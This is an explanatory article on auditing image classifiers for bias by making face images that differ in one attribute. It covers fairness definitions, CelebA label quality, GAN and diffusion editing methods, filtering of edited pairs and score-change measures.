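# Auditing image classifiers by attribute: what prediction scores show about bias and feature importance

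## Prediction scores, attributes and definitions of fairness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label, such as "smiling" or "blond hair". An attribute audit changes one visible characteristic of a picture, such as hair length or skin tone, and measures how the scores change. Researchers use these audits to check whether a classifier treats social groups differently and to rank characteristics by how much they affect its output. Much of the published work concerns faces.

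In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a face a score of 0.62 for "smiling". An auditor adds a beard without changing the mouth or anything else, and the score falls to 0.48. The classifier labels any image that scores above 0.5 as "smiling", so adding the beard changes the label to "not smiling".

The number from 0 to 1 is the *prediction score*. The classifier assigns the label when the score is above the *threshold*, which here is 0.5. An *attribute* is any nameable characteristic visible in an image, such as a beard, skin tone or the lighting. A *sensitive attribute* is one tied to a social group whose treatment the auditor wants to check. A beard is a borderline case. It is associated with being a man, but, as Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, having such a trait neither makes someone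 a member of the group nor follows from being one. The two pictures are an *edited pair*, two images meant to differ in only one attribute.

### From logit to label

Just before the score, the classifier computes a *logit*, a number that can take any value, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no label the sigmoid function then turns the logit *u* into a score *s* between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

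A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) uses this sigmoid formula for the probability that a face has a given attribute. On the invented face, the beard lowered the logit from about 0.49 to −0.08. The same drop of 0.57 would lower a score of 0.95 only to 0.91. The sigmoid is steepest where the score is 0.5, so an auditor who compares scores will see a larger effect on faces that score near 0.5 than on those that score near 0 or 1, even when the logit changes by the same amount.

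Someone has to choose the threshold. *Two-Face* (2021), an audit of commercial face-analysis services, counted a face as smiling when Microsoft's confidence value reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or when Face++'s reached 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) reports that Amazon's guidance for its own service gives 99% as the safe threshold for sensitive uses. The paper also found wrong gender predictions made with very high confidence. With a threshold of 0.99, neither version of the invented face would count as smiling, so the beard would not change the label, though it would still lower the score by 0.14.

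### Three questions about one classifier

An auditor can ask whether a classifier's scores or errors differ between groups, whether changing an attribute affects the score, and which attributes affect it most. A classifier can do badly on one of these questions and still do well on the others.

In an *observational comparison*, the auditor sorts existing photographs by attribute and compares the classifier's results between groups. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) describes a smile classifier whose reports of a smile were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, and which missed more of the real smiles of men in general. Denton and colleagues trained their own smile classifier, and its accuracy on real photographs was nearly the same for faces with beards (88.9%) as for faces without (89.4%), but the kinds of error differed. It missed 11.7% of the smiles on bearded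 faces and 6.4% on the rest, and it reported a smile on 10.7% of unsmiling bearded faces and 15.3% of the other unsmiling faces.

These figures do not establish that a beard lowers the score, because the bearded men in the photographs may have been older or smiled with their lips closed. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe a real case in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, used portraits of parliamentarians in which almost no light-skinned women have short hair. Hair length therefore varies with skin colour in those portraits, and a difference in error rates between darker and lighter women could come from either hair length or skin colour.

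In a *controlled comparison*, the auditor sets the attribute instead of relying on how it already appears in the images. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) write in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that an auditor can use photographs to show that accuracy differs between female and male faces in a particular dataset, and can use images that differ in one attribute at a time to show that the attribute affects accuracy.

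That holds only if the edit changed the intended attribute and nothing else. According to Denton and colleagues, a large change in score may mean that the classifier responds to the attribute or to some other difference between the two images. In their generated faces, adding makeup often altered the hair as well. This is an example of *entanglement*, in which editing one attribute tends to change others that went with it in the training data.

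The three answers can differ even when the edits are perfect. If error rates differ between bearded and beardless faces because of something that merely accompanies beards, the controlled comparison will find no effect. A beard may also lower every score slightly but barely change the error rates, because few faces score near the threshold. A ranking of attributes adds another complication, because the top attribute may be one that should matter, such as the shape of the mouth in a smile classifier. The attribute the auditor is interested in may rank tenth and still be the only one that gives cause for concern.

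### Equalised odds and counterfactual fairness

Two formal definitions of fairness correspond roughly to the two kinds of comparison. Let *Y* be the true label of an image (1 for smiling, 0 for not smiling), *Ŷ* the label that the classifier assigns, and *A* the sensitive attribute, also 0 or 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, say that a classifier satisfies *equalised odds* when

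$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Equalised odds means that among people who are smiling, the classifier reports a smile equally often in both groups, and among people who are not, it wrongly reports one equally often in both groups. If one treats the beard as the sensitive attribute for illustration, the classifier of Denton and colleagues fails both conditions, with a gap between the groups of 5.3 percentage points for people who are smiling and 4.6 for people who are not. The definition extends to scores. If the score is statistically independent of *A* once *Y* is known, every threshold yields labels that satisfy equalised odds.

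Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of the true label, the prediction and the group. An auditor can therefore check it without examining the classifier's internals. However, situations with different causes can produce the same statistics, and no oblivious test can distinguish them. The criterion also takes the true labels as given, so a classifier that matches them perfectly always passes.

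*Counterfactual fairness* compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define it in *Counterfactual Fairness* as the condition that

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every prediction *y* and every other value *a′* that the sensitive attribute could take. Here *a* is the person's actual value of the sensitive attribute and *x* stands for their other observed features. *Ŷ* with a subscript is the prediction that would follow if an intervention set *A* to that value, and the probabilities allow for background factors that nobody has observed. In words, the prediction for this individual would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different. Working it out takes three steps: infer the background factors from what is known about the person, set *A* to its other value, and compute everything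 that follows from the change, including the new prediction.

Working out "everything that follows" requires a causal model, an explicit account of what causes what. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Suppose that people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Changing a person's race while holding their aggressiveness fixed then changes the likely colour of their car, and therefore the likely price. The pricing rule fails the definition even though it doesn't use race. The definition also doesn't require accuracy. A classifier that gave every image the same score would pass, while a perfectly accurate one can fail if the sensitive attribute is one of the causes of the true label.

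There is seldom an agreed causal model for a photograph. If the sensitive attribute is sex, for example, it is unclear whether the hypothetical version of a woman's portrait should have a beard, a heavier jaw or shorter hair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone has chosen which hypothetical worlds to consider. An edited pair of images reflects one such choice. Denton and colleagues choose not to edit sex or gender, and edit only observable traits.

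*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice matters by measuring both kinds of fairness on the same classifiers, which were trained to detect blond hair. For the counterfactual test, the researchers edited visible sex characteristics, such as facial hair and jawline, in photographs of real faces, and human annotators discarded bad edits. After ordinary training, the original and edited images received different labels in 10.3% of pairs, and the largest gap in equalised odds between the sexes on the original photographs was 47.1 percentage points. When the researchers trained a classifier with a penalty for treating the two images of a pair differently, the share of pairs with different labels fell to 2.5%, but the gap grew to 51.0 points.

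The researchers attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex in the photographs. Their causal model does not treat sex as a cause of hair length, so the edits left it unchanged. A classifier that has learned to disregard jawlines and beards can rely on hair length instead. When the researchers edited hair length directly, the label changed on 20.4% of images, compared with 15.3% under ordinary training. A further training method that reduced this dependence lowered the gap in equalised odds to 13.2 points, with 4.4% of pairs still receiving different labels. The two definitions therefore do not inherently conflict. But passing a test on edited pairs is no evidence about attributes that the edits held fixed, and neither formula determines whether a particular change in score is unfair.

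### Two meanings of "per-attribute score"

In this literature, "per-attribute score" can mean either of two things. One is the audited classifier's score for its own label as an attribute varies, such as 0.62 for "smiling" without the beard and 0.48 with it. The other is the output of a separate detector for each attribute. A beard detector might give the invented face 0.03 before the edit and 0.97 after it, but these scores only measure whether the picture shows a beard, not how the smile classifier behaves.

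*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) is an early example of the detector sense, with a separate neural network for each of 40 facial attributes. Auditors can use detectors to measure how often attributes appear in images, but the detectors can distort the results. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an attribute classifier, used it to label 10,000 images from an image generator, and compared how often each attribute appeared there and in real photographs. The average difference on faces was as low as 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, but at least 3.25 for attributes that lie on a spectrum. Many images have logits near the threshold for the spectrum attributes, so a slight shift in the logits changes many labels. Part of the larger difference may therefore come from where the detector's threshold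 lies rather than from a change in the images.

### CelebA and its forty labels

Most of the studies above use CelebA, a dataset that Liu and colleagues built for training attribute detectors. It holds 202,599 photographs of about ten thousand celebrities, and each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels. Some labels name objects (eyeglasses, necktie), many describe hair or facial features, and a few are plainly judgements, such as "attractive". A professional labelling company supplied the labels, but Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found no description of how the company assigned them.

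Wu and colleagues had two people label 1,000 of the images independently. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset and counted how often CelebA gives the two copies contradictory labels. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) asked LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures, yes-or-no questions about another 1,000 images. Its answers matched CelebA's labels 79.5% of the time. Lu and Zhong class 16 of the attributes as objective, 14 as semi-subjective and 10 as subjective. The table compares the three measurements for nine of the attributes.

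| CelebA label | Disagreements between two annotators (of 1,000 images) | Contradictions in CelebA (of 5,068 duplicate pairs) | Matches between LLaVA-NeXT and CelebA (of 1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 970 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 986 |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 919 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 881 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 871 |
| Heavy makeup | 181 | 249 | 782 |
| Pale skin | 237 | 144 | 226 |
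| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 591 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 592 |

The "Smiling" label, used in many of these audits, is moderately reliable, with two careful people disagreeing on one face in seven. The label for pale skin is much less reliable. When reviewers rechecked the faces on which LLaVA-NeXT and CelebA differed on this label, they agreed with the model 406 times and with CelebA 368 times, so the label is a poor basis for any audit of skin tone.

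CelebA's labels can be wrong even for attributes on which annotators agree. The two annotators rarely differed about beards, yet when Wu and colleagues checked 500 faces that CelebA marks as bearded, they judged that 39% had no beard. They suspect that short facial hair caused the errors. The error rates that Denton and colleagues report for bearded and beardless faces therefore compare two groups that CelebA had sorted badly. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports that CelebA's labels were 85% accurate across all 40 attributes, based on a manual check. Classifiers learn the mistakes. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a network trained on corrected labels for "mouth slightly open" scored about 10% higher on F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections, than one trained on the original labels.

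The labels are also unevenly distributed. For "narrow eyes" and "double chin", *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* found that always guessing the more common label beat the best earlier detector. *Attention IoU* (2025) cites a finding that 13 of the attributes are extremely unbalanced by gender expression. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.79 between lipstick and the "male" label, and of 0.80 between lipstick and heavy makeup. Such correlations make it hard to vary one of these attributes alone.

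Park and He treat "male" as a record of how annotators perceived a face, because the people in the photographs were not asked their gender. Their main subject is the "attractive" label. Annotators gave it to women more often than to men, but looking older and masculine, rather than youthful and feminine, lowered a woman's odds of receiving it much more than a man's. A classifier that reproduced those judgments perfectly would repeat this disparity and still satisfy equalised odds.

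## Making images that differ in one attribute

The main difficulty in making edited pairs is entanglement, where changing one attribute also changes another. CelebA has few faces with heavy makeup but no lipstick, and hardly any women with beards, so a program trained on it has few examples from which to learn to change these attributes separately.

In the audits of 2019 and 2020, researchers generated faces with neural networks and changed an attribute by changing the network's input numbers. Editors that take a photograph and a written instruction have since replaced most of these generators. But many of the field's findings still come from the older audits, and with their methods researchers can calculate how editing one attribute also changes another, which is much harder to do with a commercial editor.

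### Attribute vectors

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs two neural networks. The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores images as real or generated. The two train against each other until the generator's images are hard to tell from photographs. The list of numbers that produces an image is its *latent code*, **z**, and the set of all possible codes is the *latent space*. Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA, with codes of 128 numbers.

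To add a beard, they needed to know which direction in the latent space leads from beardless faces to bearded ones. CelebA has labels for beards, but its photographs have no latent codes, because a GAN runs only from code to image. The researchers therefore trained a third network, an encoder, to recover the code from a generated image. They ran labelled photographs through it to obtain 800 codes for faces with the attribute and 800 for faces without, and fitted a linear classifier to most of these codes. Such a classifier divides the latent space with a flat boundary. The *attribute vector*, **d**, is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, scaled to length 1. The edited image is

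$$G(\mathbf{z} + \lambda \mathbf{d}), \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

A positive λ adds the attribute, a negative one removes it, and values in between give a partial edit. The starting code **z** is random, so both images in the pair are synthetic.

The linear classifier will use anything that separates the two sets of codes. If the bearded men in the sample smile less than the other people, moving along the "beard" direction will also close the mouth, which would ruin an audit of a smile classifier. Denton and colleagues therefore chose photographs in which smiling was equally common with and without the attribute, and they also balanced the "male" label. Balancing smiles seems to have worked, since the mouths looked unchanged in a sample of edits the researchers inspected. But balancing the "male" label did not fully work, because moving along the makeup direction sometimes added or removed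 a beard or changed the length of the hair.

Some accompanying changes may be welcome. The researchers considered it appropriate, for example, that the vector for youth also altered hair colour and baldness. But they warn against treating the latent space as a causal model. It contains only associations, so the method cannot distinguish a change caused by age, such as grey hair, from one that is merely correlated with makeup, such as a new haircut.

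### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a publicly available GAN trained on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid people to rate the attributes of each face. Ratings from a trained classifier would have cost less, but the classifier's own biases would then have entered the edits. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model to the ratings. The model gives a normal vector **n** and a hyperplane, the flat surface on which the attribute takes a neutral or borderline value.

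To build a series of images, the researchers move a random code to the nearest point on the hyperplane, which gives a face that is neutral in the attribute, and then take evenly spaced steps along the normal in both directions. For several attributes at once, they project the code onto each hyperplane in turn and repeat until it lies on all of them, which took fewer than 50 rounds. They then step along each attribute's direction, separately and in combination, to produce a grid of matched faces. Their main experiment used 1,000 grids of eight faces, covering two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders.

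The normals of different attributes are rarely perpendicular, so a step along one usually changes the others. An invented two-dimensional latent space shows the problem. A code's hair-length score is its dot product with **n**ₕ = (1, 0), and its femininity score is its dot product with **n**_f = (0.6, 0.8). The code (0, 0) is neutral in both. To shorten the hair by one unit, an auditor moves from (0, 0) along −**n**ₕ to (−1, 0). The hair-length score falls to −1 as intended, but the femininity score also falls, to −0.6, so the face looks more masculine too.

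The remedy is to subtract from the hair direction the part that lies along the femininity normal:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{n}_h - (\mathbf{n}_h \cdot \mathbf{n}_f)\,\mathbf{n}_f = (1,\,0) - 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.64,\,-0.48).$$

The new direction is perpendicular to **n**_f, since 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. Each step along **v** changes the hair score by 0.64, so shortening the hair by one unit takes 1/0.64 steps backwards and ends at (−1, 0.75). There the hair score is −1 and the femininity score is still 0. With more attributes, the researchers use the same method to make each direction perpendicular to the normals of all the other attributes.

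Before this *orthogonalisation*, shortening the hair of the StyleGAN2 faces also made them look more masculine, but afterwards that change was no longer apparent. The skin-colour series hardly changed, because the skin-colour direction was already almost perpendicular to the others.

The stronger the correlation, the farther the corrected method must move the code. In the example, the code moves 1.25 units instead of 1 to change hair length by the same amount. If the dot product of the two normals were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the distance would be 3.2 units, and codes that far from the usual range may produce strange faces. Orthogonalisation also removes only linear relationships, and only those with attributes that someone has measured. Lengthening a man's hair often still added a beard, although people had rated facial hair. When the researchers changed dark-skinned men into women, earrings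 tended to appear. Nobody had rated earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them.

### Fader networks

An auditor can try to keep an attribute out of the latent code during training, rather than look for it in a finished latent space. *Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) does this with a Fader network, a design other researchers published in 2017. An encoder turns a photograph *x* into a code *E*(*x*), and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from the code and a separate number *a* for the attribute, such as gender. A discriminator is trained to predict *a* from the code, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. If the code then carries no information about the attribute, the decoder can get that information only from *a*. To edit a photograph, the auditor encodes it, changes *a* and decodes it again.

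Even with gender kept out of the code, the decoder can associate it with other attributes. If the women in the training photographs smiled more than the men, raising *a* towards "female" may also add a smile. Joo and Kärkkäinen therefore supplied correlated attributes, such as smiling and age, as further inputs during training and held them fixed during editing. They also kept only the changes within the area of facial skin and pasted these onto the original photograph. For gender, they made seven versions of each face, with *a* ranging from −2 to 2, although the training images covered only −1 to 1.

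The skin mask prevents accidental changes to hair and background, but it also limits what the audit can measure. When the network feminises a man's face, he keeps his original haircut. Any change in the classifier's score is therefore due to the face, and the pair of images does not show how hair affects the score. Unlike Denton and colleagues, Joo and Kärkkäinen also edit gender and race directly.

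### Edits that follow a causal graph

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) argues that editing one attribute should sometimes change others too, whereas the precautions so far treat most such changes as contamination. If a person were older, their hair might well be grey, so an image that aged only the skin would not show what the classifier would receive. The paper's method, ImageCFGen, needs a graph of which attributes cause which, and it follows the three steps for counterfactuals that Kusner and colleagues used in their definition of fairness.

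Suppose the photograph shows a young person with dark hair, and the graph contains an arrow from youth to grey hair.

1. *Abduction.* An encoder infers a latent code **z** from the photograph and its attribute labels **a**. The code stands for everything about the picture that the labels leave out.
2. *Action.* The auditor changes the label "young" from 1 to 0.
3. *Prediction.* An equation estimated from the data recalculates the value for grey hair, given the new age. The generator then produces an image from **z** and the updated labels **a**_c.

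In one line, the edited image is

$$\mathbf{x}_c = G\big(E(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{a}),\, \mathbf{a}_c\big).$$

Age affects hair colour but not the reverse, so giving a person grey hair would leave their age unchanged. An attribute vector cannot represent which attribute causes the other.

The method depends on the causal graph, which the researchers supply themselves. They estimate the equations from data, but acknowledge that data cannot determine which causal model is correct. Two models can match on all observations, and on the average result of every intervention, and still differ on what would have happened to a particular individual. The main experiment on CelebA uses a simple graph in which hair colour, pale skin and a fringe do not affect one another. The link from youth to grey hair appears in a supplementary analysis. The researchers did not edit the "male" attribute because they saw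 no way to draw a causal graph for it that social bias had not influenced.

In ImageCFGen, Dash and colleagues compare the edited image with a reconstruction made from the same **z** and the original labels, rather than with the original photograph. The generator does not reproduce a photograph exactly, even when no label changes, so a comparison with the photograph would include reconstruction errors in the difference in score. This precaution applies to any method with an encoder. Dash and colleagues describe ImageCFGen as an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment.

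### Instruction-based editors

Most current editors are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to images in many small steps and train a network to predict the noise. The trained model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and subtracting the predicted noise step by step, with a text or label steering the result. InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion editor from 2023, edits an existing photograph according to a written instruction. Jung and colleagues used it to make the edited faces for their comparison of fairness definitions. Their instructions were "turn the woman into a man" and the reverse, and two numerical settings controlled how closely the result followed the photograph and the instruction.

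Unlike the older generators, this approach lets the auditor start from real photographs and needs no new training for each attribute. Jung and colleagues chose it because earlier editors had produced poor images or altered attributes that should have stayed fixed. They also argue that fully synthetic faces may differ from the photographs a classifier is used on in practice.

But an editor that follows text instructions has no vector to orthogonalise. Its edits depend on the wording of the instruction and on associations it learned from its training data. InstructPix2Pix tended to remove makeup when it made a woman's face more masculine. Jung and colleagues did not correct this, and told their annotators to accept changes in makeup because the filter would otherwise have discarded many pairs for that reason alone. Some of the finished pairs therefore differ in makeup as well as sex characteristics,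 and either could explain a change in the classifier's label.

An editor may also fail to make a change that is rare in its training data. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built an editor with an internal layer of named attributes, such as "smiling" and "young", that the user can switch on or off. The editor adds limited noise to the photograph, then removes it under the new setting. At every step, it recalculates a mask of the regions to which a classifier for the attribute is sensitive, and pulls the image outside the mask back towards the original. In tests with smiles, the average pixel difference between the edited images and the originals was about 31% lower than with L-DVCE, a rival diffusion method.

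The researchers then asked both methods to put beards on women. A classifier detected the beard in 74.8% of cases after L-DVCE's edits, though the facial hair looked pasted on. The figure for the new method was 1.3%, because that method left the faces almost unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the method avoids images that contradict the correlations in CelebA. For an auditor it is a serious fault, because one reason to make test images is to get combinations of attributes that photographs lack. An auditor who used this method to test how beards affect women's scores would find no effect, because hardly any of the women would have beards.

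### Unrequested changes in current editors

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editors on about a million images. They gave each editor sequences of four instructions about hair, accessories or the direction of the head, and counted the unrequested changes. To detect these changes, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, to record eight characteristics of the face before and after every edit, such as hair colour, beard, hat and glasses. If an editor was told to make the hair red and also added stubble, the stubble counted as an unrequested change.

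Across all the editors, 100 instructions produced about 25 such changes. The table gives averages for the five editors tested on CelebA. Face similarity, computed with a face-recognition model, measures how recognisable the person remains. The last column is an automated score for how well the editor carried out the instruction without altering the rest of the image.

| Editor | Unrequested changes per 100 instructions | Average fall in face similarity over four edits | Instruction score (out of 100) |
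|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 13.8 | 29.9% | 79.6 |
| Bagel-Edit | 15.7 | 30.3% | 76.2 |
| Flux Kontext-Pro | 17.8 | 28.7% | 68.4 |
| Qwen-Edit | 21.6 | 32.7% | 72.9 |
| Flux-Dev | 64.0 | 89.4% | 31.4 |

Many of the errors follow a pattern. Several editors straightened the hair or turned it brown when asked only for a bob cut, and added a handlebar moustache when asked for mutton-chop sideburns. Nair and colleagues take this as a sign that the editors have learned spurious correlations, the problem Denton and colleagues had with makeup in 2019. Almost all the editors also made more unrequested changes to old faces than to young ones, and more to men's faces than to women's. Dark-skinned men were affected most.

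The counts depend on Gemini's descriptions, which matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time, so some of the recorded changes may be errors in the description. Beards and moustaches are two of the eight characteristics, which could explain part of the gap between men and women, though not the gap between men with darker and lighter skin. Skin tone is not among the eight, so an editor could lighten every face without adding to the count.

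In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether image editors change a person's skin tone or apparent race without being asked to. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial categories, two genders and six age groups. Three open-weight editors applied 20 instructions to each portrait, producing 5,040 edits. The instructions described roles or situations, such as a senior executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned race, skin tone or gender. According to the two AI models that scored the results, the editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of the images. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of the edits to Indian portraits and 1% of the edits to White portraits.

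Human raters confirmed that the change in skin tone differed by race, but they saw less lightening overall. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the AI models' ratings averaged 0.46 to 0.64 points above 3 for the three editors, while human ratings of the same 500 images averaged 0.18 to 0.22 points above 3. The difference between racial groups is therefore better established than the percentages. The roles in the instructions also call for much larger changes than "add a beard", so smaller edits to the face may lighten the skin less.

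A side effect that varies by group is especially damaging to an audit. Suppose that an edit changes each attribute *j* by an amount δ_j, and that one unit of attribute *j* shifts the classifier's logit by β_j. The total shift is then approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \sum_j \beta_j \delta_j.$$

Suppose that adding a beard lowers the logit by 0.5 on every face, but the editor also lightens dark skin by one unit, which raises the logit by 0.2. The editor doesn't change light skin. The auditor will measure a shift of −0.3 on dark-skinned faces and −0.5 on light-skinned ones. The difference comes from the lightening, so it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier responds less to beards on dark skin.

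More detailed instructions help somewhat. Seo and colleagues began each instruction with an AI-written description of the original person's skin tone, facial structure, hair and other visible features. With FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed apparent race the most, this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black portraits and by 0.06 for White ones. It also weakened the edits, lowering the score for carrying out the instruction by an average of 0.43 points.

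### Checking the edited images

Since every method leaves some entanglement, auditors need to measure what each edit actually changed. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected five human ratings of each attribute for every image in their grids. They used these ratings, instead of the generator's settings, as the record of what the image showed. In one grid, the generator was set to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the researchers counted the face as male. Auditors can also use such ratings to correct statistically for side effects, but only for those the raters were asked about. The project needed about 520,000 ratings, including those for the 5,000 faces used to find the directions, which cost roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

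Denton and colleagues had no such ratings and named them as a priority for future work. They defined the quantity to measure as the average difference people perceive in a second attribute when the auditor edits the first. For an ideal makeup edit, the perceived difference in hair would be zero. AI models can now supply ratings at a fraction of the cost, but the disagreements in the two 2026 evaluations are a reason to check them against people's ratings first. Seo and colleagues' AI raters also judged edits more successful than people did, so they probably failed to flag some that the editor had barely carried out.

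Realism matters because a classifier may respond to visible flaws. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked raters how fake each face looked and discarded faces with an average rating of "likely fake" or worse. Oueslati and colleagues counted how often a standard face detector failed to find a face after an edit, which happened in 2.4% of their images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's. Dash and colleagues found that people could not tell edited images from unedited ones. However, the unedited images were reconstructions, so this test could not reveal flaws common to everything the generator produces.

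To check that an edit has preserved a person's identity, researchers usually run both images through a face-recognition network and compare the lists of numbers it returns. This works well when the edit adds a hat, but the similarity is harder to interpret when the edit changes the shape of the face, because a successful edit also lowers it. Nair and colleagues left out changes to the nose and jawline for that reason. An image that the editor barely changed, as with the missing beards on women, will easily pass the identity and realism tests, so auditors also need to confirm that the intended attribute is different.

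A control edit is a change that should not affect the label, so it indicates how much the classifier's output varies in response to irrelevant changes. Dash and colleagues tested a classifier for the label "attractive" by mirroring some images from left to right and brightening others. Mirroring changed the label of 7.3% of the images and brightening changed 19.2%, while an edit to black hair and pale skin changed 18.0%. Brightening changed labels in both directions about equally, whereas the hair and skin edit changed them mostly to "attractive". Counting changed labels without their direction would miss this difference and make brightness look as important as skin and hair. Denton and colleagues ran a related check on their smile classifier by generating faces from codes between those of two faces classified as smiling. The classifier also labelled 98% of these as smiling, which suggests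 that small movements in the latent space do not by themselves make it erratic.

### What filtering does to the sample

Discarding bad edits improves the remaining pairs, but it also changes which faces the audit covers. Jung and colleagues began with 720 edited pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another public collection of face photographs. Five annotators judged each pair against a list of ten features, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge and makeup. The researchers kept a pair if at least three annotators called it correct. This left only 230 pairs from CelebA and 144 from LFW, which form the test sets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

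Five other annotators then checked the remaining pairs. They judged by majority vote that the edit had changed the apparent sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6% of the LFW-CF pairs. They also checked whether blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same, which on average they had in 96.0% of the CelebA-CF pairs and 93.8% of the LFW-CF pairs. These are good results for an image editor, but an error rate of several per cent is not negligible when the most consistent classifier in the study gave different labels to only 2.4% of the CelebA-CF pairs. The annotators did not check whether age, skin tone or hair length had stayed the same.

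In CelebA, the annotators rejected 57% of the edits that started from a photograph of a woman and 80% of those that started from a photograph of a man. The researchers had drawn equal numbers of each, so about two thirds of the surviving originals must show women. An average over CelebA-CF therefore gives more weight to women made to look like men than to men made to look like women. The original 720 pairs were also balanced between blond and other hair within each sex, yet Jung and colleagues report that most of the blond people in CelebA-CF are women. Rejecting edits appears to have restored part of the correlation between hair color and sex that the sampling had removed. For LFW, the paper gives rejection rates of 70% and 69%, but the number of pairs fell from 632 to 144, a loss of 77%.

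Filtering could also remove images of the people an audit is about. If an editor makes more mistakes on dark-skinned men and older people, as Nair and colleagues found, a strict filter will discard more of the pairs that show them. The remaining pairs will show the faces the editor handles best, and the classifier may also make fewer mistakes on those faces.

Balakrishnan and colleagues deliberately removed faces that raters had placed in the middle of the range for gender, skin colour or hair length, along with those that looked fake. This reduced the sample from 8,000 images to 5,713, and leaving out children and teenagers brought it to 5,335. The remaining faces fall into clear categories, but few are androgynous or have medium skin tones, and many of the eight-face grids must have gaps. An auditor can report rejection rates for each group, as Jung and colleagues did, and weight the accepted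 pairs so that both directions of an edit count equally. Weighting does not help with kinds of face for which the editor never produced an acceptable pair.

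## Measuring bias from changes in the score

After filtering, an auditor has a score *f*(*x*) for each original image *x* and a score *f*(*x′*) for its edited version *x′*. The auditor can combine thousands of these score pairs into one measure of bias in several ways, which can produce very different results. In the invented example below, an auditor adds a beard to five faces and runs a smile classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

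| Face | Score without beard | Score with beard | Change in score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.48 | −0.14 | smiling → not smiling |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 | not smiling → smiling |
| C | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 | smiling both times |
| D | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 | not smiling both times |
| E | 0.52 | 0.46 | −0.06 | smiling → not smiling |

### Score changes and label changes

*Score sensitivity* is the average signed change in score:

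$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') - f(x)\big]$$

For the five faces, the score sensitivity is −0.048. The absolute version, $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x') - f(x)\rvert$, ignores the direction of each change and comes to 0.088. The two differ in size because face B's score rises, which cancels part of the falls on other faces in the signed average. Denton and colleagues, who define both, use the signed version because they are looking for systematic bias. They consider the absolute version useful too, but less closely related to that aim. If beards strongly changed a classifier's scores, but in different directions on different faces, its score sensitivity would be near zero and its absolute sensitivity large.

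The other two measures use labels instead of scores. Let *y* be the label before the edit and *y′* the label after it. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose label changes, $P(y' \neq y)$, which here is three out of five. The *net flip rate* is the share that flip up minus the share that flip down:

$$N = P(y=0,\, y'=1) - P(y=1,\, y'=0) = P(y'=1) - P(y=1)$$

In the example, one face flips up and two flip down, so *N* is −0.2. Adding the pairs labelled 1 both times to each term gives the second form. The net flip rate is therefore the change in the share of images that get the label. Three of the five faces counted as smiling before the edit, and two did afterwards.

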